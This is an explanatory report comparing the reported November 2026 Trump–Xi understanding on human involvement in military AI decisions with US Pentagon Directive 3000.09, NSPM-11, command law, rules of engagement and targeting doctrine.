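# The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, compared with US and Chinese military doctrine

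## What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

The United States and China are both building AI into their armed forces, including software that finds targets and recommends plans, and drones and missiles that can pick out what to hit. Until recently, each country mostly settled for itself how much of a decision to use force should stay with people. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly agreed on this when they met on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nearly everything publicly known about the agreement's military content comes from an interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to the business channel CNBC the next day.

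Whether the agreement would change anything depends on how its wording compares with the rules each military already follows. That wording is unclear because Bessent described the agreement in three different ways.

### Bessent's three wordings

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later argued that the two countries' race for the best AI didn't affect this, since both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

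The Trump administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general. Trump finds the new term "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers usually keep "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Bessent was using the administration's sense, so his words cover the targeting software and drones that both armies are buying now. In the researchers' sense, they would restrict only machines that no army yet has.

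The first wording is the broadest, since "any military decisions" covers everything from a war plan to the choice of which incoming missile to shoot at first. But it requires very little human involvement. An officer who approves a strike is involved in it, but so is one who only watches a screen while a machine carries it out, and arguably so is the engineer who set the machine's limits months earlier. The phrasing is also odd because it has the AI making the decision and a person somehow taking part. Reuters paraphrased it as decisions that *use* AI, which is a wider category because it would include a general who decides alone after reading a computer's recommendation.

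Bessent's second wording covered only "major" actions but set a stricter requirement for them. He did not say what makes an action major, and the scope of the requirement depends largely on that definition. In discussions of weapons, autonomy usually means that a machine selects and attacks a target without further human action.

The two wordings are hard to reconcile. If a person must truly take part in every military decision, a separate ban on autonomy for major actions adds nothing. The ban adds something only if some autonomy is acceptable in minor actions, and then "any" cannot mean that a person approves each step. The wordings are compatible if "involved" is read loosely, so that someone must always have a part, even if only by switching the machine on, and must do more than that for major actions. This is probably the most sensible reading of Bessent's sentence, but neither government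 has endorsed it.

The third wording is the narrowest. It covers only the launch of an operation, not what machines may do once it is under way. It also requires only that humans be "involved", which is weaker than "not autonomous". A government could meet it without changing much, since it is hard to think of one that would want software to start a war on its own.

In this report, "the formula" refers to the two clauses of Bessent's first sentence: humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and no autonomy for major military actions. Reuters also described the agreement as requiring "other safeguards" but did not name any.

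### What the two governments have put in writing

China was the first to publish a readout, the summary a government issues after a meeting. Xinhua, the state news agency, released it on the evening of 19 November as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It has one sentence on AI, between online fraud and Taiwan. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence does not mention weapons, armed forces or decisions to use force.

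The AI sentence in Xinhua's Shenzhen readout is weak evidence of a new promise about the military. Xinhua presented it as something Xi said the two countries *should* do, whereas a few paragraphs earlier it reported an actual agreement, that "the two sides agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship. Xi had also already called for AI to develop under human control when he visited Washington in September, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

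The omission of military AI from a readout is not evidence against an agreement, because governments choose what to include. "Under human control" is, if anything, stronger than "involved", and a promise to keep all AI under human control would include military AI. China's foreign ministry does not appear to have confirmed or disputed Bessent's account.

Trump's reported words are vaguer than his Treasury Secretary's. He said that he and Xi agreed that having guardrails for AI was good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). "Guardrails" could refer to weapons, but also to hacking tools or the release of powerful commercial models. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, noted that Trump did not formally take questions in China, though presidents usually do on foreign trips. Reporters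 therefore had no press conference in Shenzhen at which to ask what he meant. The White House promoted a Fox News interview that Trump gave from the city, in a release with "Super Intelligence" in its headline. It issued fact sheets after the Beijing and Washington summits but does not appear to have issued one for this meeting.

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen that day, and the three released one joint text, a short declaration that Xinhua printed in *Full text* (2026). Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons, on which the three countries promised a dialogue about reducing risks. The declaration does not mention AI. This proves little about a two-way understanding, since Russia had to accept every line, but it means the declaration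 cannot be cited as a written source for the formula.

As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, there is no signed or joint text on military AI. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

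On the public evidence, the exchange is best described as a political understanding, and only one of the two sides has reported its military content. The lack of a written text does not by itself settle whether it is legally binding, because states can bind themselves orally. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given Denmark. But a promise is binding only if the state intends to be bound and the terms are definite enough to apply. Bessent spoke throughout of what "should" happen and defined none of his terms. If the US administration regarded the exchange as a binding international agreement, US law would require it to put the terms in writing and send them to Congress.

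Bessent is unlikely to have invented his report. He travelled to Shenzhen, had handled much of the earlier bargaining with China over AI, and could tell CNBC which subjects had not come up between the presidents. But he has no authority over the armed forces, and he was listing the achievements of a trip that had produced few others. His report could about as easily be a loose summary of a general exchange about human control as an exact account of agreed words.

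### From Busan to Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting was the fourth between Trump and Xi since Trump returned to office in January 2025. They began discussing AI gradually, more because of cyberattacks than weapons.

Trump and Xi's October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, was about trade. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, the two sides agreed to a one-year tariff truce, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths.

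AI was discussed at the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May 2026, and this became public much as it had in Shenzhen. The official readouts of the first day left AI out, but Bessent then confirmed that the delegations were discussing guardrails, according to The News' *Trump’s Beijing summit 2026*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, the China specialist Lizzi C. Lee explained part of China's motive. The American company Anthropic had just given a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Chinese officials had come to fear that such systems would leave their country's networks exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real reason to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication, but did not mention autonomous weapons.

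On the day of his September summit with Xi in Washington, Trump played down the prospect of anything more. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit nevertheless produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent had concentrated on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also announced that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English readout from Shenzhen still uses "artificial intelligence". After the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing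 AI at all because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump may have changed his mind in the eight weeks between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, or he may never have thought of a rule about soldiers and machines as "governing AI", since it places little burden on American AI companies. The second explanation would fit Bessent's insistence that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Either way, the presidents had little time for detail. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be the next obvious occasion to put the understanding in writing.

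### Law, policy and doctrine

Soldiers get their rules from law, policy and doctrine, not directly from an understanding between two presidents. These sources differ in how binding they are and in who can change them.

No commander can waive the law, and a soldier who breaks it can face trial. For US forces, the law includes the Constitution, the statutes Congress passes and the treaties the country has joined. The United States and China are also both subject to the law of armed conflict, which among other things forbids attacks aimed at civilians.

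Binding policy consists of rules that an executive authority makes for its own organisation. The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, governs autonomy in weapons mainly through one such policy, Directive 3000.09. People in the department have to follow the directive, but its leadership can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Doctrine is a military's official teaching on how to fight. Commanders use it to learn what has worked and to share a common vocabulary. American commanders are expected to follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else. A sentence in a doctrine manual about keeping people in charge is therefore good evidence of how officers expect to fight, but it doesn't reliably show what they are forbidden to do.

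China has comparable layers, but different bodies write them. The National People's Congress passes laws. The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, issues the regulations and orders that bind the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA keeps most of its operational doctrine secret, so foreign analysts reconstruct it from textbooks and from articles by Chinese military scholars, neither of which are binding.

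Trump is commander-in-chief and Xi heads the Central Military Commission, so each could turn their oral understanding into a binding order without asking a legislature. Bessent mentioned no such order in the remarks Reuters reported. Without one, American and Chinese officers continue to follow their existing rules.

### One ship, several decisions

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. A common American version has six steps: find something of interest, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval to use it, fire, and assess the result. Software can take over any of these steps separately, so a military may let machines do all the finding and tracking but leave approval to a person. Software that only recommends a target or a plan, while a person formally decides, is a decision-support system, and most definitions of an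 autonomous weapon exclude it.

A warship under missile attack illustrates the possible human roles. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies 5 metres above it, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile then takes about 90 seconds to arrive. A supersonic missile at 700 metres per second takes about 40. In that time the crew must recognise the threat, choose an interceptor, fire it and, if it misses, fire again.

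If the computer proposes each shot and an officer has to approve it, the officer is *in* the loop. If the captain has set the system to fire automatically while an officer watches and can stop it, the officer is *on* the loop. If nobody can intervene once the system is running, people are *out* of the loop. These terms describe what the system allows, which may differ from what a person can do in practice. With five missiles arriving at once from different directions, an officer on the loop may not have time to judge whether to press the stop button.

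The ship's computer, not its crew, sets the order in which it shoots at missiles, but people made the decisions that led up to this. The captain decided to allow automatic fire, perhaps hours earlier. An admiral approved the rules on when the ship may shoot. A president or a party leader sent the ship to those waters. The decision to start an operation is usually made near the top of the chain of command and the decision to strike one target near the bottom, and a single approval at the top can lead to thousands of strikes.

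Sometimes a single decision belongs to more than one level. For example, the ship's software might work out where the missiles came from and recommend hitting the launcher on the coast. The strike would follow the same six kill-chain steps as any other target, but politically it could be the first attack on another country's soil and start a war.

Bessent's wordings would have different effects on this ship. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would cover every interceptor the ship fires, if its defensive computer counts as AI. It may not, because many such systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. The ban on autonomy would allow automatic defence unless shooting down missiles is a "major" action. The wording about launching a "major military operation" would not cover the ship's defence, and would become relevant only when a person or an AI proposed to strike the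 coast.

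## What does the Pentagon require of people when a weapon selects its own targets?

On 5 June 2026, five months before he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have issued the update, so this report compares the formula with the January 2023 version.

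The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the new version. A 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but that notice can stay private. Still, the Pentagon published the directive in 2012 and again in 2023, and a missed deadline does not repeal the existing text. Department directives can run for up to ten years, according to an analysis of the 2023 version by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, so this one could remain in force until January 2033.

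The 2023 rewrite made modest changes. According to Lawfare, it was mainly meant to clarify the 2012 text, which some leaders in the department had taken as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news report, described the directive's core as unchanged.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets but lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.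 The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, although people often use that word only for machines that nobody is watching.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. The Army could use one to destroy truck-mounted air-defence launchers. In the first design, the munition sends video to a soldier, who taps on one launcher, and the munition then steers itself into it. This weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software spots the launchers, ranks the ones the soldier has picked and times the dive, because the directive allows all of this as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

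In the second design, the soldier draws a square on a map and the munition attacks any launcher of a certain model that it recognises inside the square. This is an autonomous weapon, even if the soldier can call it off, because the soldier has named only a model and the munition selects the individual targets. A weapon that attacks only a specific group of targets selected by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, remains semi-autonomous. The directive expressly says that a general class of target, or one model of vehicle, does not count as such a group.

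The word "intended" makes the boundary less clear, because a weapon's classification depends partly on how people plan to use it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and they still count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the ships the operator chose. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded strait with no particular ship in mind, the missile would select its own target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but leaves the final decision to attack to an operator.

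### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A second rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Neither rule requires a person to approve each target.

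The Congressional Research Service also interprets human judgment over the use of force as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive's structure supports this reading. It defines a class of weapons that select targets without an operator, then sets out how officials can approve them. If "human judgment" meant a human in the loop, no weapon in that class could pass, and the approval process would have no purpose.

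An officer makes most of the judgments about the munition that searches a square before launching it. The officer has to consider whether enemy launchers are likely to be there, what else the software might mistake for one, how many civilians are nearby and how long the munition should search. If the munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, it searches 50 square kilometres an hour, so a square with sides of 10 kilometres would take two hours. A launcher that stood alone when the officer gave the order could be parked beside a bus by the time the munition finds it, and nobody has to look again before the munition dives.

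The same reasoning explains why US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have got this wrong. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons, but they have said it may be compelled to if its competitors do. According to Just Security, the directive shows that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This is compatible with the absence of a ban, since the directive requires case-by-case approval for such weapons and no approval is publicly known. Officials could change this practice by signing an approval under the existing rules.

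Under a loose reading of "involved", the directive already requires of these weapons everything in Bessent's first clause. It has no equivalent to his second clause, against autonomy in major actions.

### Testing and two rounds of approval

All weapons the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must undergo realistic testing. For the munition, this means flying against an opponent who is trying to fool it, for instance with decoys and jamming, while testers look for behaviour its designers did not expect. The tests must also give sufficient confidence that it will stay within the area and time limits its commander set. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The munition cannot get that input if its radio is jammed, so the Army would have to build it to end the engagement, perhaps by flying into empty ground. The control screen must show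 trained operators which actions they take and which the machine will take.

Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 directive weakened the standard. The 2012 directive aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the policy section of the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence". The change is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the newer directive's chapter on testing still uses the word "ensure". No set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

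Before formal development, the hunting munition also needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The three must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the Army has a test plan and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

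For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", after the early work on the technology, so engineers can build and fly experimental versions without asking the three officials. But the directive counts any operational use as fielding, so sending even a few prototypes to a war would need their approval.

Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman have to approve the munition again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and upkeep. The Army must by then have demonstrated that the controls and training allow appropriate judgment, that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that the final legal review is complete. A working group from the department's policy, engineering, testing and legal offices, among others, supports both reviews. The group puts the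 paperwork together and senior officials make the decision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense in 2023.

Suppose the officials approve the munition for use against launchers in open desert, and a commander later wants to use it against trucks full of soldiers in a city. The targets and surroundings are substantially different, so the new version has to go through both reviews again. Until it passes, commanders may use the munition only as originally approved. But the directive would not rule out the new version simply because it targets people.

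The reviews also don't involve judging whether a particular attack is "major", because officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use. The same two approvals cover one munition fired at one launcher or a thousand fired in the first hour of a war, as long as the mission falls within what the officials approved.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons do not need the senior reviews. The table applies the directive's categories to a few imagined cases.

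| Weapon and use | Class | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier picks one launcher on a screen and a munition homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's computer shoots down a salvo of missiles while an officer watches | Operator-supervised, defending a crewed ship | No |
| A weapon protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones while an operator watches | Operator-supervised, defending an uncrewed vessel | No |
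| A microwave device chooses which approaching vehicles to stall | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |
| A munition hunts for a model of launcher while a soldier watches and can cancel | Operator-supervised, used to attack | Yes |
| A munition hunts for the same launchers out of radio contact | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption for the ship reflects the problem of the 90-second missile. It applies to attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough that they could overwhelm the defence, and it also covers the defence of bases with people on them. The weapon may engage only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. In the Pentagon's dictionary, materiel covers military equipment generally, so the exemption seems to include an attacking aircraft with a pilot on board.

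A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if it also has a mode in which it is meant to select its own targets, so the Army could not avoid review by calling that mode optional. The Army would, however, initially decide which category its weapon belongs in, and the under secretary for acquisition only has to ensure that the department's rules require programmes to document an exemption. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

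The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries involved. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers the two rounds of approval and the checks that go with them, but the separate requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, the Congressional Research Service reports.

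There is little public evidence on how strict the reviews are in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through one. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had waived the requirement. If no weapon had met the conditions, programme managers may have kept a person in charge of selecting targets to avoid the review, which would suggest the directive was working, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted at the time. When campaigners asked about reviews in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons.

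### What lies outside the directive

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's air-defence network and chose which computers to disable would need no approval under the directive, even if this had the same military effect as destroying the launchers. The directive also excludes mines, although a mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. Its other exclusions are unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as by laser or wire.

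The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It would not cover a surveillance drone that found a convoy and followed it for hours without a human pilot, even though the drone would have completed several steps of the kill chain. It normally doesn't cover decision-support software either. Other rules may apply to these systems.

The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations, and that the US had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons when the directive came out.

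The directive's requirements all concern the design and use of weapons, which is towards the bottom of the chain of command. They do not address who may start a war or approve a campaign. The directive would not cover an AI that drafted a plan for a blockade, but Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" would if officers let the AI decide the plan.

### What Trump's June memorandum changed

NSPM-11 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive on weapons that select their own targets, and to review it every year from then on. The memorandum did not itself change the directive. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and remain consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

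The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass. Under this definition, software cannot be part of the chain, so an officer cannot hand command to a program. The officer can still use a program that selects targets, because the definition does not restrict who or what carries out each step.

The memorandum's requirement that all AI adopted by national security agencies be controllable could matter more. It defines this as being able to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". That is hard to reconcile with a munition that searches for targets out of radio contact, since nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. The Pentagon could reply that engineers can study the results and correct the software before the next launch. If the updated directive instead required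 monitoring during the attack, it would be stricter than the 2023 text. But the same policy section of the memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests lighter testing and review, and the memorandum leaves the Pentagon to reconcile the two aims.

The memorandum's clause making commanders responsible covers only obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention strikes, although the memorandum opens by praising an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out the mission. A commander who misuses the munition is still answerable under the law of war and US military law.

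NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Biden's memorandum came with a framework listing uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid. Directive 3000.09 is a separate Pentagon policy, so it stayed in place.

Nguyen and Horowitz reacted fairly calmly to the change in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who once ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, saw more continuity than change and wrote that people had already expected an update of the directive. He doubted that others would trust this White House to carry out a policy built on accountability. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of paying lip service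 to constitutional rights.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rushed update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such accidents, hoping that allies would then restrict US access to their bases. Whether he is right depends on the missing text. Ninety days is a short time to rewrite a technical policy, and the Pentagon seems to have missed that deadline, perhaps because it is taking more care or because its leaders disagree.

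### Which words should the update change?

Human Rights Watch thinks the main problem is the word "appropriate", because the directive does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The group, which worked with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, prefers "meaningful human control", because control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The 2023 version of the directive instead deleted several references to control. A defence official explained to campaigners that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment.

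The US government has defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable up to a point. An officer defending a ship has seconds to act, while one sending a munition to search an area for two hours could often make more checks, so one fixed rule would suit neither well. Just Security adds that "meaningful human control" is just as ambiguous, so adopting it would mostly shift the argument to what "meaningful" means.

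Human Rights Watch has a stronger case about who applies the standard. The officials who decide what is appropriate belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and they do not publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot learn from past cases what the word has come to mean. The group also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would be much easier to state and would not depend on "appropriate" or "meaningful". The United States does not support a ban and has argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may be true of some weapons in some places, and it is a reason to approve those weapons, but it doesn't show that a general permission is better than a narrower one.

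*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead proposes redefining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands one. The paper argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones.

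The gap is real, but narrower than CSIS suggests. Suppose a program picks a launcher as a target and sends its coordinates to a munition, and no person approves the choice. The munition is not semi-autonomous, because the directive requires an operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets and defines an operator as a person. Together, the program and the munition select and engage targets on their own. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system to include the related equipment a weapon needs to operate, which could plausibly include the program. But the current text doesn't make clear, as the CSIS wording would, whether officials must review the program when it arrives separately, perhaps as an update to a command network that already controls approved munitions.

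CSIS wants the United States to build such software quickly and start experimenting with autonomy now. But its definition would send more systems to the senior officials for review, which would probably delay some of those systems. Software that only recommends targets, which is a large category, would stay outside the definition as long as a person had to approve each strike, even if that person approved every recommendation within seconds.

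Just Security argues for a narrower update that would keep the directive's basic categories, add guidance on how they apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and clarify what "specific target group" means. In its main example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The example raises the question of whether the drones may attack the tanks one by one as members of the group that the commander selected.

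The article suggests that the directive does not clearly show how tightly an operator must define a group, but the directive does exclude broad categories such as "any tank of this model". It doesn't address what happens when a genuine group breaks up, which is a serious omission. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the scattered tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. Other tanks could be there too, including some that have surrendered or belong to someone else. If the original selection still counts, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it has lapsed, the swarm is choosing its own targets, and this use requires approvals that the brigade may not have. A time limit on each selection would help, as would a rule that the drones must stop once they can no longer tell the chosen tanks from others.

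The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest, since Just Security also expects future autonomy to lie more in networks of connected systems than in individual weapons. Clarifying target groups would be useful whatever the Pentagon decides about command software, because a person choosing targets for a swarm faces the same uncertainty about tanks that move. Extending the directive to command software would do more to bring it closer to Bessent's first clause, which refers to decisions that AI makes, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon.

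## Which other decisions do US law and command rules leave to people?

An officer who sends a munition to search an area carries out a small part of an operation that someone more senior ordered. Bessent's clause about "major military actions" mainly concerns those senior decisions, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. US law assigns them to particular people, under rules that mostly date from before software could plausibly have made such decisions.

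### Who can order an operation

The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. By statute, orders for operations go from the president to the secretary of defense and from the secretary to the combatant commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. Each combatant commander runs US operations in a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or in a field, such as cyberspace. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, advises the president and can pass orders along, but has no legal power to command forces.

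For a planned operation, a combatant commander's staff usually drafts several options. The chairman and the secretary review them, the president picks one, and the chairman sends an "execute order" at the secretary's direction. The president can still stop the operation after that. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off strikes on three Iranian sites. He said he stopped them ten minutes before the attack, after a general told him 150 people would die.

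The decision would still legally have been Trump's even if software had drafted the options and produced the figure of 150. A president must be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, and a combatant commander must be a commissioned officer. Another statute lets the president delegate legal functions to heads of departments and other Senate-confirmed officials. A program cannot hold any of these posts, so it cannot start an operation on its own authority. But the law does not say how a president must reach a decision, so a president who signed an AI's plan for a blockade after spending one minute on it would have complied.

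An order given in advance is a harder case. A president might direct software to launch a prepared strike as soon as missiles hit a US base. The president would have made a decision, perhaps months earlier, but the software would determine whether the attack had happened and who was behind it. No statute clearly forbids such an order for conventional weapons.

### Congress and the 60-day limit

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends US forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw the forces within 60 days of the date the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorises the operation or extends the deadline. The law allows up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. Presidents of both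 parties have questioned whether the resolution is constitutional, and courts have generally declined to settle disputes about it.

The time limit applies only when American forces are in "hostilities", a term the resolution does not define. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations over Libya fell short of hostilities, partly because US forces faced little risk. The Trump administration reportedly made a similar argument in late 2025 about strikes on boats it suspected of carrying drugs, since drones carried out most of them from a safe distance. Many members of Congress rejected this reasoning both times. If this reasoning is right, uncrewed weapons make it easier for a president to fight for months without asking Congress, although a person would still order each operation.

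Congress can also refuse to pay for a war. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran. Such a ban would apply whether or not American personnel were in danger.

### Self-defence and rules of engagement

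The Pentagon's standing rules of engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued in 2005, set out when commanders may use force on their own authority, without asking the president. Much of the text is secret, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. Under the public part, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Their response must be necessary and proportionate.

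The captain of the ship under missile attack therefore needs no permission to shoot the missiles down. If the launcher on the coast is preparing to fire again, the captain may arguably strike that too, unless a superior has restricted such attacks. So a ship's captain could order the first American strike on another country's soil, which many people would call a major action, without a decision by the president.

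Identifying hostile intent means judging what other people are about to do. Software can report that an aircraft is descending towards the ship and not answering its radio, but an airliner with a broken radio might do the same. The rules leave this judgment to the commander but do not clearly require a new one for every target. A captain who switches on automatic fire can therefore in effect make the judgment in advance for anything that meets the system's criteria.

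The decision to attack is often simpler in a war, because once a senior authority declares an enemy force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for a threatening act. Machines are better suited to this decision, since they can recognise a model of tank more easily than an intention. A single declaration can allow attacks on thousands of targets, although the law of war and the limits on each weapon's approved use still apply.

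Commanders can add rules for a particular operation, though some additions need the secretary's approval. By default, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted. If the rules for an operation do not mention AI, commanders may use it within existing law and policy.

### Who approves a strike

Joint targeting doctrine describes a six-phase cycle for targets known in advance. The operation's commander sets objectives, staff find targets that serve them, and analysts match weapons to the targets. The commander then approves a prioritised list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, and a restricted list of targets that units may attack only under certain conditions.

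Doctrine most clearly expects a particular person to decide when the prioritised list of targets is approved. But the commander can delegate that approval, and one approval may cover hundreds of targets. When a new target appears after planning has finished, such as a mobile launcher that may drive away within minutes, an officer in an operations centre or a commander on the ground may have the authority to approve an attack.

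A more senior person has to approve a strike if the estimated number of civilian casualties is high enough. Analysts assess the risk to civilians in up to five stages, beginning with a check for civilian buildings near the target. If there are any, they work out whether a different weapon, fuse or angle of attack would spare them. If some risk remains, they estimate casualties in the last stage.

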